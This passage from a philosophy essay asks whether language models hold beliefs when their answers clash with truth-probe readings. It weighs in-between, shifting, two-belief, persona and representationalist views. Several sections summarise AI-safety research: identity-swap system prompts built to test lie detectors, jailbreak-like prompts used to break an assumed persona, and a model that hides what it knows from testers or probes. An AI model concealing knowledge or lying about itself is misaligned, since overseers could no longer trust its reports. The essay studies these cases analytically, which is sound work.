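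We can also infer an agent's beliefs from its conduct only if we know what it wants. If a dog keeps glancing at an unattended plate, we can guess what it believes because we know that it wants food. Smith and colleagues note that we know much less about what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. The hotel in Canberra is evidence of the model's beliefs only if the model is trying to do what the user asked. That is usually a safe assumption for a routine booking, but a poor one when we are examining the model because we suspect it of deceiving us.

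### The prompt changes the belief

Rowbottom thinks that context-dependent degrees of belief can handle the cases that led Schwitzgebel to the in-between verdict. Write D(p, B) for a person's degree of belief in p given background information B. D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1 are consistent because they concern different information. Ben's degree of belief that the bridge is closed might be close to 1 when he has the email in mind and close to 0 when he is half asleep at the wheel. Rowbottom takes the idea from the probability theorist Bruno de Finetti, who held that when we learn something new, we move to the opinion we already had conditional on that information, rather than correcting our earlier opinion.

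Antonio, an example from Schwitzgebel's first paper, sometimes feels sure that God exists and sometimes doesn't, though he has learned nothing in between. Rowbottom doubts that feelings measure belief, since we have no strong feelings about many things we take for granted, and prefers to ask how a person would bet. But if Antonio's bets changed with his mood, Rowbottom would say that his degree of belief was unstable. An in-between belief might then be just a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context.

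Rowbottom also argues that Schwitzgebel's use of context would make every belief in-between, since there are always some contexts in which a person can't recall what they believe. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a neighbour's surname, which he knew perfectly as a student and slowly forgot, so that for years he could recall it in some situations but not in others. But even when he lived across the hall, he couldn't have recalled the name while blind drunk. Schwitzgebel's excusing conditions answer this objection well enough, because drunkenness excuses a failure of memory just as a bomb threat excuses silence.

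On the shifting view, Juliet believes in equality during a debate and not in the classroom. The main objection is that this doesn't settle what she believes while mowing the lawn, when she isn't thinking about race. She still has beliefs about it then, just as people keep their beliefs while asleep. A defender of Rowbottom can reply that she keeps the whole set of conditional degrees, since it remains true while she mows that she would have a high degree of belief in equality in a debate and a low one in class. This is a fair reply, but it gives up a simple answer about Juliet and instead describes how she is in different circumstances, as Schwitzgebel recommends. Schwitzgebel's other objection is harder to answer. Juliet could be divided within a single context, for example if she accepts the conclusion of a Black student's essay on racial equality while underrating the essay.

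Rowbottom's view seems to suit language models better than people. Without added memory, a model carries only its weights from one conversation to the next, and everything particular to a conversation has to come from the prompt. It would not be surprising if a new prompt produced a new belief.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a case that they interpret in this way. To test lie detectors, they wanted an example of a model lying about itself, so they wrote system prompts (instructions that come before the conversation) telling Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Most of the prompts only gave the model a new name or developer, but one also told it how to reply if a user asked about its background. If Gemini still believed it was Gemini, it would be saying something it believed to be false each time it called itself Qwen.

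The researchers later told the model, "You can stop roleplaying now. Can you tell me about yourself?" They had tried the same request after prompts from MASK, a set of tests for dishonesty. In one of those prompts, the model plays a secret service agent who has to decide what to tell the President about a breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. The request to stop almost always brought back Gemini after MASK prompts, but it didn't after the Qwen prompts. The researchers could then get the model to say it was Gemini only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or with contrived prompts like those people use to break a model's safety training.

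Gemini might only have been obeying its instructions. To check, the researchers changed the prompt to "Pretend you are Qwen" or "Act like you are Qwen", and this time the request to stop worked. It also worked when the prompt assigned the model an obviously fictional character or a political figure. Smith and colleagues think the difference depends on how plausible the prompt is. They asked four models how likely various prompts were to turn up in real use, and all four rated the Qwen prompts as far more likely than the MASK ones. Most gave the same answer when asked about prompts they themselves would receive, though Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. The researchers concluded that an implausible prompt leads a model to pretend, while a plausible one can change what it believes about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said that it was Qwen.

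The comparison with "Pretend you are Qwen" rules out the simplest kind of obedience, but Gemini may still have been following its prompts literally. A user can end a pretence, but "You are Qwen" doesn't describe one, so an invitation to stop roleplaying doesn't apply. A model that followed both prompts to the letter would therefore act as Gemini did, whatever it believed. The test also relied on what the model said about itself, and the researchers didn't look at its activations. Still, Smith and colleagues take an interpretationist view of belief, and "Gemini believes it is Qwen" does well by that standard because it predicts that the model will keep its new name when someone offers to end the game and give it up when shown good evidence.

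Activations can also shift over a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 model to tell true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. Some of the training examples came from an "opposite day", when the user asks for false answers, so that the probe wouldn't just learn to recognise the answer the model was about to give. Then they fed the model ready-made conversations. In one of these, the model talks more and more mystically about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers to questions on that topic above true ones, and the model's own accuracy on those questions had fallen from 78% to 0%. On general science questions, its accuracy had fallen only from 99% to 95%, and the probe readings had barely moved.

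Lampinen and colleagues read this as role-play, not a change of belief. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the probe readings flipped with the side the model was taking. A story clearly presented as science fiction had much less effect. So one team at Google DeepMind sees a change of belief and another sees a change of role, but their results don't conflict. The Qwen identity was hard to dislodge, while the sides in the argument changed from one turn to the next. It is reasonable to require a belief to be somewhat stable. Rowbottom's account has no such requirement, since a degree of belief can change as fast as the context does, so it would count both results as changes of belief. Betting would normally distinguish an actor from a believer, because an actor playing Hamlet won't bet his own money that the ghost is real. It is hard to set up such a test for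 a model that has nothing of its own to lose.

The Sydney model may have been in two contexts, because it gave its answer in reply to a question, while the probe reading came from a separate run in which it processed a bare statement. A defender of the shifting view can say the model believed one thing when asked and another when reading, and was never divided at any one time. A researcher could test this by reading the activations at the answer, with the question still in the prompt, as Lampinen and colleagues did. If the probe reading still conflicted with the answer, the shifting view would have the same problem it has with Juliet and the essay.

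### Holding both beliefs

Brie Gertler seems to hold that a person like Juliet believes both that the races are equally intelligent and that they are not. Rowbottom takes a similar view of Roshini, another of Schwitzgebel's early examples, a teacher who always leaves out 1 when she lists the prime numbers but gives her class a definition that includes it. Rowbottom says that her beliefs are simply inconsistent, as even brilliant people's sometimes are, and that she will have to change one of them when she notices. If Juliet's beliefs are inconsistent too, one explains her arguments and the other explains her grading.

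Schwitzgebel finds it confusing to say only that Juliet believes both. A listener will want to know in what respects she thinks like an egalitarian and in what respects she doesn't. Once we have explained that, Schwitzgebel sees no use in adding that she has two contradictory beliefs, just as nobody would sum up a computer that crashes after print jobs as both reliable and unreliable. On his theory, nobody can fully hold both beliefs, because no one's dispositions could closely match two opposite stereotypes, though he admits that this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. He allows that a mind might store two contradictory representations, but he counts a stored representation as a belief only if it is integrated with the rest of the person's thinking. When both representations are only partly integrated, the person is in between.

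Fred Sommers tries to make the two beliefs compatible by distinguishing two ways of believing. A person can take the world to be a certain way, as an animal without language might, or she can regard a proposition as true. Juliet would then believe in inequality in the first way and in equality in the second. Schwitzgebel thinks real cases are messier. Juliet's egalitarianism isn't confined to the propositions she regards as true, since open racism shocks her. Ben might be ready to take the new route if the car ahead turns, and to drive straight towards the closed bridge if it doesn't. Both are dispositions to act, so a distinction between words and actions can't separate them.

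Borgoni (2014), in *Dissonance and Irrationality*, defends the two-belief view for some cases and makes two complaints about the in-between view. One is that it gives the wrong results when people say what they believe. Juliet has considered the matter carefully and made up her mind, so it would be odd to tell her that she isn't quite right when she says "I believe that the races are equally intelligent". If she later studied her grading and admitted that she also believed the opposite, the in-between view would count that as not quite right either. On the two-belief view, both statements are true.

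Schwitzgebel can accept this result. He thinks that saying what we believe is partly making a commitment, and that we have to live up to our words to make them true. People do question such statements, as his wife does when he says that family matters more to him than work. This partly answers Borgoni's complaint, because we don't treat people as infallible about their own beliefs. But it is easier to accept that a man who neglects his family has overstated his belief than that neither of Juliet's statements is right, when she has good grounds for both.

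Borgoni's other complaint is that the in-between view misses the conflict inside the person. A man of five foot eleven may be neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall without any inner conflict, whereas Juliet may be struggling with herself. Tumulty, who sides with Schwitzgebel, offers a way to make sense of this struggle without a second belief. Juliet may simply be trying and failing to be a full egalitarian, though we tend to assume that someone who fails at one mental activity must be succeeding at another. People often feel it when they fall short of what they aspire to, and Schwitzgebel's profile includes feelings, so it can include Juliet's discomfort. The two-belief view has an advantage here because it also offers an explanation of the discomfort. But two contradictory beliefs don't produce a struggle by themselves. Roshini, for example, is at ease until somebody points out the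 problem with her definition.

Both complaints are weaker for models. We give weight to what people say about their own beliefs because they are usually well placed to know. Models' self-descriptions are much less reliable. Marks and colleagues report that Claude referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans love sugar, and that a version of Claude running a vending business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. If the Sydney model added "and I really believe that", it would hardly strengthen the case. A theory of models' beliefs also doesn't have to explain a feeling of struggle, because nobody knows whether language models feel anything.

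The two-belief view can still be attractive for models, but for a different reason. A model's training text presumably contained both the correct capital and the common mistake, and the model may have stored both. One could then produce the answer while the probe detects the other. Whether these count as two beliefs depends partly on how one uses the word "belief". Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, use it for stored information that meets certain conditions, but they invite readers who reserve the word for opinions that people endorse on reflection to read "information" instead. Few people would object to saying that a model contains contradictory information. The claim that it has contradictory beliefs is stronger, because it implies that each piece of information guides a good part of what the model does.

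### The network and the character

There may also be two believers. Marks and colleagues develop the idea behind this in their persona selection model. They note that many others had proposed versions of it before. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including novels, speeches and arguments on web forums. To continue a story about Linda, who wants a job that her friend David secretly wants too, the network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. It becomes able to simulate many characters, or personas. Later training makes one of these, a helpful AI called the Assistant, the usual speaker in conversations with users, so a reply from Claude or ChatGPT is something like that character's next line.

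Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs to the network itself, but they think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to Linda and David. The two-believers verdict treats the network as a believer too. On this view, the Assistant believes that Sydney is the capital, because it says so and nothing in the text suggests it is lying. The network believes otherwise, and the probe has detected the network's belief. Similarly, an author can know that water boils at 100°C while writing a character who thinks it boils at 50°C, and neither of them is divided.

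Treating the network as an author and the Assistant as its character answers one of Schwitzgebel's worries about splitting the mind. If one part of Juliet believes in equality and another part doesn't, he asks how the parts would communicate and how many attitudes each would need its own copy of. An author and a character aren't parts of one mind in this way. The character has no separate machinery, so nothing needs to be duplicated. The Assistant "knows" things only because the network represents it as knowing them.

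The number of real believers depends on what the network is like, and Marks and colleagues set out a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent with its own aims, often drawn as a shoggoth (a tentacled monster from horror fiction), and the Assistant is a mask it might take off. There would then be a second believer behind the Assistant. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no aims of its own, and the Assistant is the only agent. A probe reading would then show what information the simulation uses, but no second agent would believe it. An intermediate possibility is a network with a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

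The evidence doesn't settle which picture is right. Outside the usual conversation format, trained chatbots mostly behave like plain text predictors. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the markers of a conversation, it continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. This counts against a strong-willed agent behind the mask. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the words of a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads meant an ordinary probability problem, and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%, while in many versions of the test the network from before the later training usually stayed near 50%. So something like the Assistant's preferences had spread beyond the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained network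 is no longer purely a text predictor, but they think many of the pictures can explain it, including the two extremes.

A more basic difficulty is that the Assistant is supposed to be knowledgeable, so it is unclear why a network that has the right answer would write a character who gets it wrong. Training can sometimes explain this. A developer might train a model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. Marks and colleagues imagine that such a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It might learn to play an Alice who feigns ignorance, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the network still contains the information and a probe might find it.

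No such reason is apparent in the Sydney case, or for the model that said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect. Marks and colleagues suspect that in the arithmetic case the network represents the Assistant in two incompatible ways, as knowledgeable and as someone who says "No" to simple questions, perhaps assuming they are trick questions. They compare the network to an actor given inconsistent stage directions. If that is right, the character is divided, and we can't work out what it believes by distinguishing it from the network. The character may have an in-between belief for the same reasons as Juliet. The two-believers verdict works best when the network is playing a coherent character whose information differs from the network's.

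### One case, six verdicts

Suppose the Sydney model answers "yes" when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that reads the activations at that "yes" gives the answer only a 17% chance of being true. When asked to book a hotel in Australia's capital, the model books one in Canberra. The verdicts differ about what the model believes, and they also lead us to expect different results from further tests.

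| Verdict | What the model believes | What further tests should find |
|---|---|---|
| Belief follows considered judgment (Zimmerman, Gendler) | Sydney is the capital. | The model repeats "yes" after reasoning at length, and changes its answer when it sees good evidence. |
| Belief follows conduct (Hunter) | Sydney is not the capital. | Almost every task that depends on the capital comes out right. The error appears only when someone asks directly. |
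| Belief shifts with context (Rowbottom) | It depends on the prompt. | Answers, actions and probe readings change together from prompt to prompt. The clash at the "yes" itself turns out to be a fault in the probe. |
| Both beliefs (Gertler, Borgoni) | Sydney is the capital, and it is not. | Each belief guides a wide range of tasks, and both can influence a single reply. |
| Two believers (extending the persona selection model) | The Assistant believes that Sydney is the capital, and the network believes that it is not. | When the network plays a different character, the answer changes and the probe reading stays low. |
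| In-between belief (Schwitzgebel) | Neither is quite right. | Some tasks come out one way and some the other, and no simple rule about reasoning, conduct, context or character sorts them. |

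## Whether an internal representation counts towards belief

The verdicts on the Sydney model differ greatly in how much weight they give its probe reading. The reading may show what the network believes if the network is a believer in its own right, but it is only a clue to what the model will do if belief follows conduct. Schwitzgebel also treats it as a clue, because he thinks a believer's inner workings are not part of its beliefs.

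### Belief on the surface

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel describes a superficialist about a property as someone who holds that readily observed facts alone determine whether a thing has that property. For example, someone who thinks that beauty is skin-deep is a superficialist about beauty. What counts as the surface can vary. A superficialist about cats might include the internal organs but not the DNA, so that a good enough copy of a cat would be a cat whatever its ancestry.

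A behaviourist about belief looks only at what a subject does and would do. What Schwitzgebel calls the surface also includes conscious experience and dispositions to draw inferences and form intentions. He defines inferences by what follows from them, so they belong to the surface even though they may seem to be inner workings. A person who infers that there is beer in the house, for example, will go on to say, do and feel certain things. Neurons and low-level architecture lie below the surface. They explain why a person has her dispositions, but the belief consists in the dispositions.

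Schwitzgebel's main example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. He describes an alien whose insides are as unlike ours as possible. It recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who chooses to wear them. He expects most people to say that the alien believes the dungarees are hideous. He then describes a creature as similar to us inside as possible, but with no tendency to avoid the dungarees or to agree with people who mock them. He thinks we would deny that this creature finds them hideous.

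Schwitzgebel also has a practical argument. Suppose we used "belief" only for creatures with our architecture and "schmelief" for creatures with the same dispositions but a different architecture. We would soon want a third word for what the two have in common, and we would use it for every new acquaintance whose architecture we hadn't examined. He thinks we should have been using "belief" in this broader sense all along.

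These examples are good evidence that a strange architecture doesn't rule out belief. They are weaker evidence about divided subjects, because neither the alien nor its human-like counterpart has conflicting dispositions. A representationalist could accept both verdicts and still say that when a subject's dispositions conflict, we should look inside to find out what it believes. Schwitzgebel thinks there is nothing further to find out.

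### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel counts experience as part of belief, so he thinks something with no experiences could be a borderline believer at best. He also expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. In the meantime, we will want to say things like "the robot thinks the pills are in the second drawer". If someone moves the pills from that drawer while a nursing robot is away, and the robot goes to the drawer and asks whether anybody has moved them, that is the obvious way to explain what it did.

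He therefore introduces belief*, which requires the right behavioural dispositions, and cognitive dispositions defined through behaviour, but leaves consciousness open. A language model believes* p if it meets roughly these conditions:

1. When someone asks it directly about p, it would consistently output p or something to the same effect.
2. It would often output p, or text that fits with p, when p is relevant to something else it is writing.
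3. It would rarely deny p, deny what plainly follows from p, or produce text that reads like an admission of ignorance about p.
4. When p and its other beliefs* plainly imply a further claim q, and q matters to the truth of what it is about to write, it will usually write q, or else "enter a state that facilitates the future output of Q".
5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model meets new evidence against p.

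Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves the conditions vague and says that an attribution of belief* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand. In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes eggs to waffles, and sometimes declined to choose. He concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* on such matters, but that they might well believe* that Paris is the capital of France. Newer models should rarely make the manganese mistake, but the question about waffles and eggs has no right answer for a better model to settle on.

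### Quasi-beliefs

David Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* similarly describes the systems we talk to as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes p if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, so people who reject interpretationism can use it too. He admits that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map, for example, quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape.

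Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt can invert a model's quasi-beliefs. Congdon thinks that if telling the model to play a villain reverses them, they are predictions tied to a context rather than a psychological state. Chalmers answers the general charge that models are too unstable to interpret. He thinks that interpretation needs only a core of consistency and that current models have a fairly large one, though they are too inconsistent on some subjects to have quasi-beliefs about them.

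This is a good answer to the general charge. A model playing a villain isn't much of a problem for it either, since a sensible scheme for interpreting behaviour would allow for acting, as we do with people. But the answer concedes that a divided model may have no quasi-belief about Australia's capital if its behaviour on the subject is inconsistent enough. We would then still have to decide how much inconsistency is too much, for quasi-belief instead of belief. With Schwitzgebel's five conditions, we at least know what kinds of consistency to look for.

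### Two routes to the in-between verdict

Schwitzgebel thinks that robots could one day be "at best in-between cases of believers, despite being paradigm believers*", because they might do everything a believer does but have no experiences. For this reason, a model could be an in-between believer of every proposition, including that Paris is in France. The verdict would be the same for a model that said "Canberra" and behaved consistently, so we learn nothing from it about the clash in the Sydney case.

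Juliet, the professor in Schwitzgebel's example, is in between for a different reason. She is conscious, but her dispositions about one subject conflict. A model's dispositions can conflict in the same way whether or not it is conscious, and they can conflict about Sydney while the model plainly believes* that Paris is in France.

| | Dispositions about p fit together | Dispositions about p conflict |
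|---|---|---|
| Conscious subject | Believes p | In between about p |
| Subject with no experiences | Believes* p, but only in between as a believer | In between about p, even by the standard of belief* |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, reject the claim that belief requires consciousness. They argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while we were still unsure whether they had experiences. They add that, as far as they know, Schwitzgebel has never shown that dispositions to have experiences explain anything that behavioural and cognitive dispositions can't. His defence in the superficialism paper is practical. When we ask what a friend believes about plaid dungarees, we partly want to know what she is silently thinking about a boyfriend who wears them.

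The alien example is persuasive about how we would talk, and Schwitzgebel himself suspects that insisting on consciousness may soon look old-fashioned. The Sydney case doesn't depend on who is right. If consciousness isn't necessary for belief, a model can still be in between because its dispositions conflict, and a probe reading could affect the verdict only through such a conflict.

### What a contrary probe reading adds

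Suppose the Sydney model says "Sydney" however the question is worded, books hotels there for people visiting the Australian parliament, and corrects users who mention Canberra. Suppose also that the probe still gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a reading of 0.17. By the five conditions, this model believes* that Sydney is the capital and is not an in-between case. Its activations may well contain the right answer, much as an old notebook may contain a correct address that its owner never looks up.

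A second model might have the same reading and give the same answer to the direct question, but write "Canberra" when planning a trip. This model is in between because its conduct is divided. The reading may help explain the division, but it wouldn't change the verdict if we already knew everything the model would say, infer and do.

The difference is easier to see in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example of an artificial believer, the language agent, which combines a language model with a file of memories written in ordinary sentences. When the agent makes a plan, a program selects the relevant memories and gives them to the model. If the file contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the agent will plan accordingly. If we deleted the part of the program that retrieves memories, the sentence would still be in the file but would no longer affect the agent's plans, and a superficialist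 would say that the belief* had gone.

In practice, nobody knows everything a model would do, so a contrary reading is a reason to run more tests. The reason is stronger if the state behind the reading affects behaviour. Marks and Tegmark showed that swapping activations can change a model's verdict on a statement, which suggests that such states often do. But in the Sydney case the model answered "yes" despite the low reading, so the state may not have had its usual effect there. A more direct experiment would push the activation towards "true" and see whether the trip planner switches from Canberra to Sydney.

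Schwitzgebel's use of "superficial" is puzzling. If superficial facts are the ones that are easy to observe, a model's activations seem to qualify, since anyone running the model on their own computer can print them. A person's silent thoughts are much harder to observe, yet he counts them as superficial. He can reply that activations are easy to obtain but hard to interpret. A better reply comes from his practical argument that belief should include what we care about when we ask what someone believes. We care about architecture only so far as it supports behaviour, inference and experience.

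A more serious difficulty concerns a model that conceals what it knows. A person who lies all her life without a slip has different silent thoughts from an honest believer. Belief* leaves such thoughts out, so a model that never let the truth show would count as believing* its own lies. The best response is that concealment normally has a purpose. The model would act on the truth if concealing it no longer served that purpose, and this disposition counts even if the occasion never arises. If the model wouldn't use the truth in any situation, it's hard to see what it would mean to say that the model is hiding it. But testers may be unable to create the situation that would reveal the disposition, or may not dare to. A probe might then be the best evidence about the model's dispositions.

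### States that facilitate later output

The fourth condition for belief* mentions a state inside the model, so architecture may seem to matter again in Schwitzgebel's account. Suppose a model writing a guide to Australian politics believes* that Sydney is the capital and that the parliament meets in the capital. It should then write that the parliament meets in Sydney, or enter a state that makes it likely to write this later.

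The condition identifies the state only by its effect on what the model writes, so the state could be a pattern of activations, a note in a memory file or anything else with that effect. Truth probes instead measure how closely an activation resembles the activations for sentences that people have labelled true. A state could get a low score from the probe and still make the model likely to write that the parliament meets in Sydney, and it would then count in favour of the belief* about Sydney.

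The fourth condition does depend on a model's internal state in one way. Two models could write the same guide, word for word, and both stop before mentioning the parliament. If only one had entered the facilitating state, only that one would meet the condition on this occasion. Superficialism allows for this because the two models differ in what they would have written next.

The word "facilitates" needs a limit, though, because almost anything can slightly change the probabilities a language model assigns to words. Suppose some state raises the chance of "Canberra" after "The parliament meets in" from 0.1% to 2%. That is a twentyfold increase, but the model will still write something else 98% of the time. If effects that small counted, nearly every model would be divided about nearly everything, since training text is full of both mistakes and corrections. It is more reasonable to require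 that the state would make the model commonly write the claim when it is relevant. A probe reading can then be evidence of a real division only if the state behind it is strong enough to change what the model writes in some ordinary situations.

### Beliefs as stored causes

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) make the fullest case against Schwitzgebel in *Against dispositionalism*. They hold that to believe something is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation, which is stored in the mind much as data is stored in a computer.

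Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument against dispositionalism is about causes. A glass doesn't break just because it is fragile, since something has to hit it. Likewise, they say, a disposition to fetch beer won't move anyone without a mental event to set it off. The dispositionalist could reply that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, which could be neural or psychological. But they think no neural kind corresponds to a given belief. If the cause is psychological, the obvious candidate is a representation, and representations then have the causal role that beliefs were supposed to have.

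They support this with an old experiment on sorting cards. People told to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions select the same cards, so it is natural to explain the difference by the form in which people represent the task. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions, but that only restates what needs explaining.

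Schwitzgebel notes that we do explain things by dispositions, as when we say that the glass broke because it was fragile. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that such explanations can be useful. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps us understand why he has no credit card debt, but in their view it doesn't reveal the mechanism. The question is whether "belief" should name the mechanism or the pattern it produces. Schwitzgebel compares belief to extraversion. Something in the brain makes people extraverted, but even if it turned out to be a single switch, extraversion would still be the pattern of behaviour and feeling, not the switch. This seems right about extraversion but is less obvious for belief, because we think of beliefs as combining to produce new ones, and personality traits don't do that.

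Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the cases seem puzzling because their descriptions leave things out. On their account, Juliet stores racist and egalitarian beliefs in separate fragments, and different tasks draw on different ones. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. A forgotten name may still be stored but hard to retrieve. Access comes in degrees, because representations can differ in how many mental processes can use them, in how many situations, and with how much effect on behaviour.

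Once access comes in degrees, the two sides can agree about much of what a divided model will do. Suppose the model can use the representation of Canberra when planning trips but not when answering questions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably say that the model has two contradictory beliefs, if it has beliefs at all, while Schwitzgebel would say that it is in between. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account also predicts that the model contains two separate representations, so a researcher might be able to alter one without altering the other. That would be evidence for fragments, though Schwitzgebel could accept it and still deny that a fragment is a belief.

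Schwitzgebel objects that representationalists have to specify which representations a person has stored, which one causes a given inference or action, and how someone can partly believe something. The question about causes may be easier to settle for language models than for people, because researchers can alter a model's activations one at a time and watch what changes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest using reaction times to find out what a person has stored, since people should be faster to confirm that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127. That test won't transfer directly to a standard language model, which puts every token through the same layers.

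Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory also supports probes less than it may seem to. They think a representation is a belief because it follows the laws psychologists have discovered about how people acquire, store and change beliefs. In a 1959 experiment, people did a boring task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell someone else it had been fun. Those paid $1 later said they liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that $1 was too little to justify lying, so these people changed their belief about the task to avoid thinking badly of themselves. A pattern of activations that separates true sentences from false ones may not behave this way. So a strict representationalist has as much reason as Schwitzgebel to deny that a probe reading alone reveals a belief.

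### Conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein, two philosophers who rebuilt an earlier truth probe and found that it failed on negated sentences, propose a standard designed for language models in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025). They look inside the model because its behaviour offers too little evidence, partly because betting tests don't work on a system that can't collect winnings. They don't claim that belief always requires an internal representation. Researchers can, however, inspect and change any number inside the model, and restart it with no memory of the last test.

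They look for a mechanism by which the model marks claims as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to output. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

**Accuracy.** The representation should usually be correct on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well.

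**Coherence.** The representation should be logically consistent and stay the same when a claim is reworded. If it represents "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also represent the two joined by "and" as true, in either order.

Under the uniformity criterion, the representation should work the same way across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities would also work on statements about plants or job applicants.

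For an internal representation to count towards belief, the model should use it in producing its output. One test is to push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and see whether the model's advice about rain gets worse.

The use criterion matters most in the Sydney case, and it brings Herrmann and Levinstein close to Schwitzgebel. Neither standard gives much weight to a representation that doesn't affect what the model does. They differ most over uniformity. A model might track truth in one way for cities and in another for arithmetic, and still say and do everything a believer would. For Schwitzgebel, this makes no difference to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein would say that the model tracks truth in some sense but has no single belief-like representation. They admit that requiring uniformity goes against the spirit of theories that don't require representations,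 but defend it as useful to researchers who want to read beliefs on subjects where nobody knows the right answer.

Schwitzgebel requires stability, while Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its beliefs at another. This difference matters in cases like the conversation about chakras, in which the probe readings on that topic reversed. A representation could meet all four conditions at each moment and still change too easily for the model to have a belief* about the matter.

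Researchers train truth probes to match the facts, so when a model gives a wrong answer, the probe is still likely to give the right one if the activations allow it. Disagreement between the two is therefore easy to find and easy to mistake for hidden knowledge. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately begin with true beliefs and leave the detection of systematically false ones for later. But if the Sydney model is simply mistaken, the method would need to detect a false belief.

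Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four conditions to real models. They trained linear probes on activations and on the output of single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions for truth that were consistent across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have attitudes such as belief, at least on some standard theories.

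This is the best support in this debate for taking internal representations seriously, because it tests whether models use them as well as whether they are accurate. But the result is about how models work in general, and a model that usually relies on its representation of truth may fail to do so on one question. The Sydney answer looks like such a failure, so we can't infer from the general result that the low reading was guiding anything at the time.

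### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probing can't show whether a state is a belief. Their main alternative is acceptance, an idea from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An engineer designing a lift might assume that it will always be full, and rely on this consistently throughout her calculations, without believing it.

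Acceptance can therefore pass many of the tests that researchers use for belief. But a belief should stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence, while what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. The engineer will drop her assumption when she estimates the electricity bill, although she has learned nothing new about passengers. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too crude to detect this difference. They raise the same worry about fragmented beliefs, which a researcher would have to observe in many contexts.

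A probe's results depend on the categories researchers choose. In work on a language model trained on Othello games, labelling the squares as black or white gives very different results from labelling them as the player's own or the opponent's. A probe trained to find truth might instead have found what experts widely believe, since the two coincide on almost every sentence in a training set.

Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation, and they argue that researchers likewise need to know what a model does before they can work out what its parts are for. They think the study of internals will be part of the explanation, but not the largest part.

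Their objection is strongest against probes that researchers have tested on one set of sentences in one setting. Researchers can also run a probe while varying the context, so the objection doesn't rule out using activations as evidence. But varying the context isn't enough to tell fragmented belief from acceptance, because both can change with it. For the Sydney model, a researcher would need to change the evidence and the stakes separately. She might show the model an official page about Canberra in one test, and in another tell it that a wrong answer will send someone to the wrong city. If only the evidence changes its answer, the model was probably expressing a belief. If the warning alone makes it say "Canberra", its earlier "yes" looks more like acceptance.

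## What experiments find when an answer and a probe disagree

An answer and a probe can disagree even when the model isn't divided. The model may be unsure, it may say "yes" whatever the question, or the probe may have learned to detect something other than truth. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by experiment, and the dispositional account doesn't treat them all alike.

### Uncertainty and confident clashes

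When researchers first found that probes answered questions slightly more accurately than the models did, some compared the gap to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested that comparison on two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They took a model's answer to be the option it assigned the higher probability, trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were.

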